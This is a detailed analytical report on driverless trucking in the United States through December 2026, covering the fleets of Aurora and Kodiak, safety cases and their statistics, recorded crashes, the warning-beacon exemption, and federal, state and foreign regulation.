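In the spring of 2025, Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat. A couple of weeks later, Paccar, which makes the Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks Aurora was using, asked for observers in the cab. Aurora complied, although it thought its system did not need them. Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) presents its next generation of trucks as the way to run without this "partner-requested observer". Aurora bought those trucks from International and had the engineering company Roush fit the equipment. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) describes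 cheaper hardware designed to last a million miles.

Aurora counted 100,000 driverless miles by early October 2025 and 250,000 by January 2026, the latter according to its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026). *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) puts the total at 440,000 by June. Because the new trucks were only just starting work, nearly all of those miles were driven with a person in the cab who could presumably have braked in an emergency.

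| Operator | Where | Who is aboard | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, International trucks | Highways in Texas and nearby states | Nobody behind the wheel | A handful in July 2026, about 200 planned by year-end |
| Aurora, Paccar trucks | Texas highways, including Dallas–Houston | Observer | Most of Aurora's 25 trucks in July 2026 |
| Volvo, with Aurora's system | Texas | A person, until a driverless start planned for early 2027 | Early commercial service |
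| Kodiak, oilfield | Permian Basin, Texas and New Mexico | Nobody | 37 trucks at the end of September 2026 |
| Kodiak, highway | Dallas–Houston, Dallas–Laredo, Fresno–Los Angeles | Safety driver | Driverless start planned by the end of 2026 with five trucks |
| Einride | Between two company sites in Marysville, Ohio | No cab | Two trucks in October 2026 |

Aurora's year-end target of 200 trucks depends on how quickly Roush can work. Aurora (2026) expected Roush to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year, or about 83 a month, in October. Going from 25 trucks to 200 would take about two months at that rate, so a slow start could make Aurora miss the target.

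Kodiak has the largest fleet with empty cabs, but those trucks haul sand at low speed for Atlas Energy Solutions, mostly on oilfield roads. They had worked about 58,000 paid hours by the end of September, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026). On highways, Kodiak hauls freight for customers such as J.B. Hunt and Werner with safety drivers aboard. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reported in September that the trucks were completing the Interstate 45 run without anyone taking control. Kodiak had not yet launched its driverless highway service on 1 December, according to the introduction to Fisher's interview with a company executive, *Inside Kodiak AI’s push toward driverless long-haul freight* (2026).

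Berthiaume (2026) reports in *Ikea to debut autonomous middle-mile delivery* that the launch customer is IKEA, which had run a four-year pilot with Kodiak. Five trucks would drive a 219-mile stretch of the route between IKEA's warehouse in Baytown, near Houston, and its store in Frisco, north of Dallas. A person presumably has to drive the rest. A lone driverless truck thus has its own matching problem, because a human driver has to be waiting where the automated stretch ends. That is easier to arrange than a platoon, since the place never changes and one local driver can serve many trucks.

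Several other developers have not yet reached regular driverless highway service. Waabi, a Toronto company fitting its system to Volvo trucks, had aimed to remove the driver in 2025 but postponed the launch until Volvo had finished validating the vehicle. Torc, a Daimler subsidiary, and Plus, which works with the owner of Scania, MAN and International, have both aimed to launch in 2027.

People may still help a truck remotely when its cab is empty. Kodiak AI's *best of 2025* mentions a software update that reduced its trucks' need for this help, so the trucks still get it in some situations.

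Kodiak's targets also indicate what it hopes to charge. It wants 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2027, bringing in more than $50 million a year, or about $250,000 per truck. At the $30 an hour used in the earlier examples, that would pay a driver for about 8,300 of the 8,760 hours in a year. Benefits, recruitment and insurance push the cost of a driver above $30 an hour, but even at $45, a truck would have to replace about 15 hours of driving every day of the year for the haulier to break even.

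### Building a safety case

Before removing the driver, these companies write a safety case for the truck. Aurora published the outline of its own in 2021. Its top-level claim is that Aurora's self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, and five other claims support it. The last column below gives examples of evidence that would be relevant to each supporting claim, not Aurora's own list.

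| Supporting claim | Meaning | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Proficient | The truck drives safely when everything works | Track tests, simulated cut-ins, supervised miles |
| Fail-safe | It stays safe when a part fails | Tests in which engineers disable a sensor or brake circuit |
| Continuously improving | The company finds and fixes safety problems | Records of incidents and the changes that followed |
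| Resilient | It copes with misuse and events nobody can prevent | Security tests, trials with other drivers behaving badly |
| Trustworthy | The company itself deserves confidence | Audits, training records, staff's power to stop operations |

Engineers break each claim down into statements they can test. For example, the "fail-safe" claim might include the statement that the truck can still reach the shoulder and stop after losing its main power supply. This requires the computer to detect the loss, a second supply to power the brakes and steering, and the truck to find a place to stop. To support the statement, the team could cut the power at highway speed on a test track, with full and empty trailers, and record what happens each time.

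The argument also has assumptions, which are often its weakest part. If both power supplies run through the same connector, the truck may pass every track test and still lose both supplies when that connector corrodes. A reviewer therefore has to look for missing hazards as well as check the evidence for the listed ones. Outsiders mostly can't do this, because companies publish outlines and summaries but keep the evidence private.

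Kodiak uses a method called probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often each hazard arises and how often the truck would handle it badly. If a truck met a stopped car in its lane once every 100,000 miles and failed to respond one time in 10,000, it would hit such a car once every billion miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 encounters without a failure. On the road, those would take 3 billion miles, but a simulator can produce them quickly.

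For comparison, the Cascadia in NHTSA's track tests hit the stopped car in up to a quarter of repeat runs at some speeds. A driverless truck's braking has to be thousands of times more reliable than that. The accuracy of the simulated result also depends on how well the simulator reproduces rain, glare and dirty sensors.

### What 93 percent measures

In September 2026, Kodiak AI (2026) announced that its Autonomy Readiness Measure for highway driving had reached 93 percent. This is the share of claims and evidence in the company's highway safety case that are "materially complete". It does not measure the chance of a safe trip, the share of situations the truck can handle, or how the truck compares with human drivers.

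By Kodiak's measure, its safety case was 84 percent complete in February, 86 percent in April and 91 percent in July. Wallace reports that it had reached 99 percent by the company's November earnings call. The percentage doesn't show how important the unfinished items are. If the safety case had 1,000 items, 93 percent would leave 70 unfinished, and those could be paperwork or tests of the backup brakes. In November, the remaining work included safety assessments and verification of primary and backup controls as well as documentation, so some of the most important work was in the last one percent. CFi.CN reports that Kodiak will not start driverless highway service until the safety case is complete.

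Kodiak itself decides when an item is complete. A team that is still looking for hazards should sometimes find new ones, which would add items and lower the percentage complete. Every percentage Kodiak has published for the highway case is higher than the one before. Kodiak may simply have finished items faster than it added them, but outsiders can't tell from the percentage alone. A monthly count of new hazards would give them more information.

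Kodiak's 100 percent figure applies only to its oilfield safety case. The company treats highways as a separate case because a sand truck on an oilfield road seldom meets traffic moving at 70 mph.

### Two hundred million miles

The most convincing evidence would be a better crash record than that of human drivers, but fatal crashes are so rare that collecting this evidence would take a very long time. NHTSA reported 5,340 deaths in large-truck crashes in 2024. Trucks drove roughly 330 billion miles, so the rate was about 1.6 deaths per 100 million miles. The rate of fatal crashes was slightly lower, about 1.5, because some crashes kill more than one person.

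If a fleet has crashes at a rate r per mile, the chance that it drives M miles without one is

P = e^(−r·M)

The driverless trucks' clean record becomes persuasive when a fleet exactly as dangerous as human-driven trucks would have had only a 5 percent chance of achieving it. Setting that chance, P, to 0.05 gives M = ln(20)/r, or about 3/r. With r at 1.5 per 100 million miles, M is 200 million miles.

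The same formula works for less serious events. The table uses the national averages given earlier for all heavy vehicles or large trucks. It counts each injured person as a separate event, which slightly understates the miles needed.

| Event | Rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one | Multiple of Aurora's 440,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal crash | 1.5 | 200 million | 455 |
| Truck runs into the vehicle ahead | 20 | 15 million | 34 |
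| Person injured | 49 | 6 million | 14 |

Aurora's record is too short to settle even the injury comparison or to reveal a dangerous truck. A truck with ten times the human rate of fatal crashes would still have a 94 percent chance of driving 440,000 miles without a fatal crash.

The 200-million-mile requirement is a minimum because it assumes no fatal crashes. One fatal crash raises it to about 316 million miles, even if someone else caused the crash, unless the human rate also excludes crashes that were someone else's fault. If driverless trucks had half as many fatal crashes per mile as human drivers, a fleet would need about 700 million miles for an even chance of proving that they were safer. If they had 20 percent fewer, it would need about 4.5 billion miles.

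The target also depends on the baseline. The national rate includes crashes on city streets and crashes involving old trucks or drunk drivers, while driverless trucks run on selected highways. If human truckers on those highways had half the national rate of fatal crashes, the target would double to 400 million miles.

Between October 2025 and June 2026, Aurora added roughly 40,000 miles a month, and at that pace 200 million miles would take about 400 years. A fleet of 200 trucks, each driving 200,000 miles a year, would take five years, and 5,000 trucks, Kodiak's target for the end of 2029, would take about ten weeks at the same rate. The proof can therefore come only after thousands of these trucks are on the road, or after a smaller number have been there for years.

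Developers offer indirect evidence of safety. They count supervised miles and how often the safety driver has to step in, and they compare the truck's reactions with those of an attentive human in simulated emergencies. Aurora also recreated 29 fatal truck crashes on Interstate 45 between Dallas and Houston and concluded that its system would have avoided all of them. These reconstructions are useful evidence about human mistakes, such as speeding or looking away, but not about crashes that a computer might cause and an ordinary driver would not, because such crashes cannot appear in records of human driving.

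### Crashes on record

In April 2022, a TuSimple truck travelling at highway speed on Interstate 10 near Tucson swerved left across the road and hit a concrete barrier. The safety driver had switched the automated system back on without resetting it properly, and the computer then carried out a steering command that was about two and a half minutes old. At 65 mph, a truck travels about 2.7 miles in that time. Nobody was seriously hurt.

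TuSimple blamed human error. That explanation is hard to accept, because a driver can be expected to make such a slip and the software could have discarded any command more than a fraction of a second old. A safety case is meant to catch this kind of failure, which no number of simulated human crashes would have uncovered.

A month later, another tractor-trailer forced a Waymo truck off Interstate 45 south of Dallas and drove away. The Waymo truck was driving itself, and its safety driver needed hospital treatment. Unlike TuSimple's crash, this one provides little evidence about the system, beyond showing that a truck cannot avoid some collisions.

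Aurora reports zero collisions "attributed" to its system. That count could exclude crashes the company blames on someone else, and many truck crashes may be of this kind because other vehicles often hit trucks from behind. A driverless truck that brakes for a shadow or stops in a bad place could cause such a crash and still be counted as the vehicle that was hit. The total number of collisions per mile, with a description of each, would be a fairer measure.

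### Drivers, safety groups and police

The Teamsters, the union that represents many American truck drivers, wants a trained person in every heavy truck. In August 2026 it sued to overturn California's new rules for driverless trucks. Days later the state issued its first test permits to Aurora and Kodiak (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). The union argues that a driver can notice smoke from a tyre or a shifting load and can help at a crash, and that driving is one of the better-paid jobs open to people without a degree.

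Developers reply that it is hard to recruit long-distance drivers and that human drivers will keep the shorter trips at each end. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, has said he expects today's truck drivers to be able to retire as truck drivers. Fleet and employment figures support that expectation for the next few years. A truck that runs 20 hours a day, seven days a week, does the driving of at least two people, because federal rules cap a driver at 70 hours on duty in eight days. Kodiak's 5,000 trucks would therefore replace at least 10,000 drivers, about half a percent of the 2.2 million Americans who drive heavy trucks.

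This reassurance weakens as driverless trucking expands. The first jobs to go would be on long, simple highway routes, and the national average is little help to a driver who lives along one of them. Recruitment trouble also comes partly from pay and weeks away from home, so it does not show that current drivers would be glad to lose their jobs.

Safety groups object mainly that the companies assess the safety of their own trucks. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety wants federal performance standards and public data first. The companies point to their safety cases, their clean records and the thousands of people who die in crashes with human-driven trucks. On 1 December 2026, Kodiak published a voluntary safety self-assessment, its first since 2020. The company had ten trucks in 2020, each with a safety driver, and before the new assessment it put dozens to work with no one aboard. People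 in other vehicles bear most of the risk of a mistake but have had little information about the trucks' safety.

Ordinary roadside inspections depend on a driver, who answers an officer's questions, has their licence and hours checked, and works the brakes and lights while an inspector looks underneath. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, which sets inspection practice across North America, has designed a different routine for driverless trucks, in which a trained inspector examines the truck before it leaves and the truck then sends data on its condition to officers along the route. In 2026 Kodiak connected its trucks to PrePass so that inspection data reaches state enforcement systems, according to Disrupts' *Kodiak AI and PrePass link autonomous trucks to US roadside systems* (2026). PrePass is a service that lets trucks with good records pass weigh stations without stopping.

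Such a system could make routine checks more thorough, since inspectors see only a small share of ordinary trucks on any day. Emergencies are harder to handle. In November 2026 a law firm was still drawing attention to a stalled bill on first responders and automated vehicles (Walford, 2026, in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*). The firm's complaint concerned Waymo's robotaxis, but a truck also has a trailer of unknown cargo and a large tank of diesel. A firefighter who reaches a wrecked truck with an empty cab has to phone the company to learn what is in the trailer and whether the truck might move.

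## Rules for driverless trucks, 2018 to December 2026

The United States has no federal permit for a driverless truck. NHTSA does not approve vehicles before sale and has no standard for automated driving, so a truck that meets the ordinary rules on brakes, lights and mirrors can be sold regardless of what software steers it. The rules on operating a truck are harder to meet, because regulators wrote them assuming a person would be in the cab.

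### Duties with nobody to perform them

As late as 2017, the Department of Transportation held that a trained driver had to be at the wheel of a commercial truck at all times, no matter how automated the truck was. In October 2018, the department announced in a policy document that "driver" did not have to mean a human and that FMCSA would no longer assume someone was on board. Operators of driverless trucks have relied on that interpretation since.

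The interpretation works well for rules about the driver's body, such as those on medical checks and rest, because a computer needs neither, but it does not help with rules that require someone to do a physical task.

| Subject | What the rules expect of the driver | Truck with an empty cab |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | A commercial licence, a medical certificate, drug tests | No one to test |
| Rest | At most 11 hours' driving after 10 hours off | No one to tire |
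| Condition of the truck | A check before setting off | A technician can do it at the terminal |
| Load | A check within the first 50 miles, then at least every 150 miles or three hours | No one to do it, though sealed trailers are generally exempt |
| Breakdown | Warning triangles on the road within ten minutes | No one to do it |

The lack of an hours limit for driverless trucks is worth a lot of money. Aurora's route from Fort Worth to Phoenix takes more than 15 hours of continuous driving, according to Husch Blackwell's *Autonomous Trucking Developments*, so a lone human driver would have to stop for ten hours on the way. This advantage depends on an interpretation of the rules, whose text FMCSA has not yet amended.

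### The warning triangles

On a divided highway, the driver of a broken-down truck must place three reflective triangles behind it, about 10, 100 and 200 feet back. On a two-way road, one of the three goes about 100 feet in front of the truck instead. If a bend or hillcrest hides the truck, the driver must place a triangle up to 500 feet away in that direction.

Waymo and Aurora asked to use flashing amber lights high on the cab instead of warning triangles. FMCSA (2023) sought comment that March on their request for a five-year exemption. They needed relief from three rules, which specify where the triangles go, require outside lamps to burn steadily, and limit warning devices to triangles or fusees, a type of flare.

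The companies supplied two studies. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute carried out Waymo's, in which 48 people drove round a test track and encountered a truck stopped on the shoulder, in their lane and after a curve. They preferred the beacons to triangles as a sign that a truck had stopped. Aurora parked a truck beside Interstate 45 in Texas and used its sensors to record how more than 7,000 passing vehicles behaved. Drivers responded to beacons and triangles at similar rates and distances, and were about as likely to move over to leave more room with either.

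Aurora's study is better because its drivers didn't know anyone was watching. But it covered one stretch of one road, with the truck on the right shoulder, and neither report describes the weather.

FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024) refused the request that December. The law allows an exemption only if it would probably be at least as safe as following the rule, and the agency found that the companies had not shown this. They had asked for "any configuration of similar effectiveness". The exemption would have covered every company running such trucks anywhere in the country, without the monitoring FMCSA thought necessary. The agency left open the possibility of a narrower request with a better-defined light.

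Public comments had split evenly, 25 in favour and 25 with concerns. Several opponents raised hills and bends, where the case for triangles is strongest. A loaded truck doing 65 mph, whose driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, needs about 435 feet to stop if its brakes only just meet the federal standard. A triangle 500 feet out therefore gives a trucker room to stop even if they notice it only as they pass it. A light on the far side of a crest might not be visible until too late. The companies offered no new data, but replied that they had tested beacons after curves and, in Aurora's case, over a hill, and that the lights sit high up.

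Their better argument was that a beacon can come on at once, while a driver may take ten minutes to set out the triangles. Setting them out is also dangerous, because the driver has to walk along the edge of a highway with moving traffic, sometimes at night.

Aurora sued the department in January 2025, arguing that the refusal would hold back the industry "for no valid or lawful reason", according to Land Line. CCJ's *FMCSA grants warning-device waiver to autonomous trucking company* reported that FMCSA gave Aurora a three-month waiver in October 2025 and that the company said it would have the case dismissed. The agency renewed the waiver three times, and Kodiak joined it.

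Aurora then applied again for a five-year exemption. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026) describes Aurora's new evidence. In the first three months, 34 trucks drove more than 500,000 miles and used their beacons for a total of nearly ten hours, without a fault or a collision while stopped.

Ten hours is very little, about 18 minutes for each of the 34 trucks. By the formula used earlier for crash-free miles, ten hours without a collision rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a light so poor that something would hit the stopped truck about every three hours. The mileage is also less relevant than it looks, because the waiver covered trucks with people aboard as well. By Aurora's own totals, its driverless trucks covered about 150,000 miles in those months.

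The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA) opposed the request. Land Line's *OOIDA pokes holes in driverless truck exemption request* (2026) gives its view that regulators should wait until the technology is perfected. FMCSA granted the exemption anyway, from 7 October 2026 to 7 October 2031. Cruz (2026), in *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks*, lists the conditions:

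- The lights must flash amber to the front and rear, from set places on the cab and at a set brightness, with a backup power supply.
- They must come on within five minutes at most, and stay on along with the hazard lights.
- The truck may not carry passengers or hazardous materials, and may use the exemption only in the area where its automated system is validated to drive.
- The operator must report every year, and within five days of certain crashes.

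These conditions resolve many of the objections in the 2024 refusal, including vaguely specified lights and missing controls. They do not resolve the objection to breadth, because any company with equivalent Level 4 trucks can join by writing to FMCSA and showing that it complies. The two studies were the same ones the agency had found inadequate, so the tighter conditions probably mattered more than the new evidence. The department's new desire to speed up deployment of these trucks must also have helped.

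Ordinary trucks are not included, although Aurora had suggested that FMCSA consider including them. If beacons are as safe as triangles, there seems to be little reason to still require human drivers to walk 200 feet down the shoulder with a reflector.

### The federal plans of 2026

Exemptions fix one rule at a time. *America Leads* (2026), the U.S. Department of Transportation's national strategy of 3 September, describes how the department plans to fix the rest by 2030. The strategy is not binding, but Fischer (2026), in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, calls it a road map that shows companies which rules to expect.

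The most important planned change for trucks is an FMCSA proposal on how its regulations should apply when no human is driving, which could cover every subject in the table above. FMCSA first asked the public about this in 2018 and had scheduled the proposal for August 2026 (Lockridge, 2026, *What DOT's Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking*). It had not appeared when the strategy came out, and the strategy gave no new date. The department was still working on the update in late October, according to Garner-Bunch (2026) in *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks*, and there was no sign of the proposal by early December. Since a proposal has to go through public comment before it becomes a rule, the regulations are unlikely to change before well into 2027.

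People who help trucks remotely can do a small part of a driver's job, such as telling a stopped truck that it may pass a roadwork cone, so it is hard to decide what to require of them. In 2023 FMCSA asked whether they should meet qualifications like a driver's, and whether a company should have to notify the agency before it runs trucks with nobody aboard.

NHTSA is further behind. It plans to set minimum performance standards for automated driving, but its first step is only a request for comment. Its entry in the government's Unified Agenda describes objective, repeatable tests and ways to predict and track safety. NHTSA agreed in 2015 to begin work on an automatic braking rule for heavy trucks, and it still has no such rule. If driving standards take as long, Kodiak could have its planned 5,000 trucks on the road years before any federal test exists for them.

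In the meantime, the agency can investigate defects and order recalls, and companies have to report crashes, but these measures apply after something has gone wrong.

Smaller changes are moving faster. In October NHTSA proposed letting automated trucks show blue-green lights while they run without human oversight (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal*). A police officer could then tell from a distance that nobody in the cab will respond to a hand signal. But other motorists could also tell, and some might cut in front of the truck, expecting it to brake for them.

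FMCSA is also writing procedures for police, firefighters and tow crews, who need to know whether the system is still on, how to turn it off and whom to call.

Hazardous cargo makes this problem worse. A driver carrying chemicals keeps the shipping papers within reach, and a firefighter can ask for them. If the cab is empty, the truck or its operator would have to send the details to the responders. In December 2025 the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, which regulates such cargo, asked for comments on shipping papers, warning placards, training, security plans and loading for trucks with nobody aboard. It has not proposed a rule, and the beacon exemption excludes these loads for now.

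None of this overrides state law. The strategy, published in September, leaves licensing and traffic rules to the states and proposes only to encourage consistency. In July Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, had asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme that would take precedence over state laws, in return for compulsory safety management systems and data sharing, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The AMERICA DRIVES Act, a House bill of 2025, would go further for trucks by letting them cross state lines with nobody aboard and exempting them from the rules on drivers. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said early in 2026 that the time had come for a national framework, but Transport Topics pointed out that earlier efforts had stalled.

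### Texas and California

Since 2017, Texas has allowed vehicles to drive themselves with nobody aboard. The owner of the automated system counts as the operator for traffic offences, and cities may not add their own rules. For the first eight years, a company needed no permission, but its vehicle had to be able to obey traffic law, be insured and carry a recording device.

A 2025 Texas law added a permit for commercial use, which the motor vehicle department has required since spring 2026. The company states in writing that its vehicles meet the legal conditions, including that they can reach a safe stop if the system fails, and gives the police a plan for dealing with them in an emergency. The state can suspend or withdraw the permit if the vehicles endanger the public. It does not test the trucks or set a minimum number of test miles, so it still relies on the company's statement until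 a problem occurs.

California, by contrast, barred automated vehicles above 10,000 pounds from its roads. Its legislature twice voted to require a human in heavy automated trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both bills, in 2023 and 2024. The state's motor vehicle department then wrote rules that opened the roads to these trucks in stages. In August 2026, Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies to get permits (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*).

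Those permits are for testing. A company first tests with a safety driver, then needs separate permission to test without one, and further permission to carry freight commercially. The department's 2025 draft rules required 500,000 test miles at each stage for heavy trucks.

Aurora's 34 trucks covered that distance in three months, and it is too short to show that a truck is safe. Human-driven trucks nationally injure someone about once every two million miles, so a driverless fleet with the same injury rate would have a 78 percent chance of finishing a stage without injuring anyone. The stages are useful mainly because the state sees the company's records before the driver leaves the cab.

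The Teamsters have sued to have the rules repealed. If they win, the old ban would presumably return. Even if they lose, a driverless truck that can run from Texas through New Mexico to Phoenix still has to take on a driver for the last few hours to Los Angeles.

### Europe, Japan and China

| Place | Rule | Date | Heavy trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Law on autonomous driving (Level 4) | In force July 2021 | Yes, in approved operating areas |
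| European Union | Regulation 2022/1426, approval of fully automated vehicles | August 2022 | Yes, within a set area or between fixed points |
| United Nations | Regulation 157, automated lane-keeping (Level 3) | In force January 2021 | Added after cars |
| United Nations | Global regulation on ADS | 2026 | Yes, in the draft |
| Japan | Revised Road Traffic Act (Level 4) | In force April 2023 | Yes, with a permit |
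| China | National pilot and transport ministry guidelines | Late 2023 | Yes, normally with a safety officer aboard |

The main difference from the United States is that an EU approval authority examines the manufacturer's safety case and tests the vehicle before the first sale. Member states then decide where it may drive. As adopted, the regulation allowed only small production runs. Germany approves the vehicle and the operating area separately, and requires a named technical supervisor who can remotely shut the vehicle down or approve a manoeuvre. This requirement settles in law the question about remote helpers that FMCSA has been asking since 2023.

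Japan also requires someone to supervise, and each prefecture's police authorities issue the permit. China has no national law for driverless vehicles yet, so much depends on local permission.

UN Regulation 157 does not cover trucks with an empty cab, because it requires a driver to take over on request. The newer global regulation covers them, and Fischer reports that NHTSA has helped to shape it. The United States has to consider adopting such regulations but is not obliged to adopt them. Its strategy calls for other countries to recognise American self-certification.

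### What the law calls a driverless follower

All these rules concern trucks that drive themselves. A following truck in a convoy is harder to classify because the person driving is in another vehicle.

A driverless following truck might count as an automated driving system if it does the whole driving task. A follower that copies its leader's lane and speed does only part of the task, because the human in front watches for hazards. If it can also operate on its own when the link fails and bring itself to a safe stop, it does the whole task in a limited setting and belongs at Level 4. A follower that simply brakes in its lane and waits for help does not qualify for Level 4.

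Classifying a driverless following truck as a towed vehicle would be simpler for hauliers, since one driver may already pull two or three trailers. Japanese officials discussed this idea for their own convoys, calling it electronic towing. The idea fits badly with American rules, which require a physical coupling strong enough to hold the trailer, and Michigan's platooning law rules it out.

The third possibility, and the worst for the operator, is that neither applies. The follower would then be an ordinary truck without a driver, which is illegal almost everywhere.

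| Place | Follower with nobody aboard | How clear |
|---|---|---|
| Indiana, Pennsylvania, Florida and others with a driver-in-every-truck rule | Not allowed | Clear |
| Arkansas | Allowed, with a driver in the leader | Clear |
| Texas, Georgia | Allowed if it qualifies as an automated vehicle in its own right | Clear only for Level 4 |
| US federal rules | No mention | Unclear |
| EU and Germany | Would probably need approval as a fully automated vehicle | Unclear |
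| Japan | Special arrangements for the 2021 trial | Case by case |
| China | Local test permits, such as Pony.ai's | Clear for the permit holder |

Whether a follower truck counts as Level 4 affects how its operator can comply with the rule requiring warning triangles within ten minutes of a stop. Suppose a follower loses its link to the leader at 65 mph and stops itself on the shoulder. If the leader's driver reacts only after the follower has stopped, and then brakes just as gently, the trucks end up about 560 metres apart. Walking back takes the driver nearly seven minutes, which leaves about three to set out the triangles, and the leader, now stopped too, needs its own. If the follower counts as Level 4, its operator can notify FMCSA and use beacons instead. Otherwise, the convoy will break the ten-minute rule at almost every breakdown.

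A developer can avoid most of the doubt by building a following truck that meets the Level 4 definition without the lead truck. In Texas, though, a truck that can do that on an ordinary highway can get a permit to travel alone.
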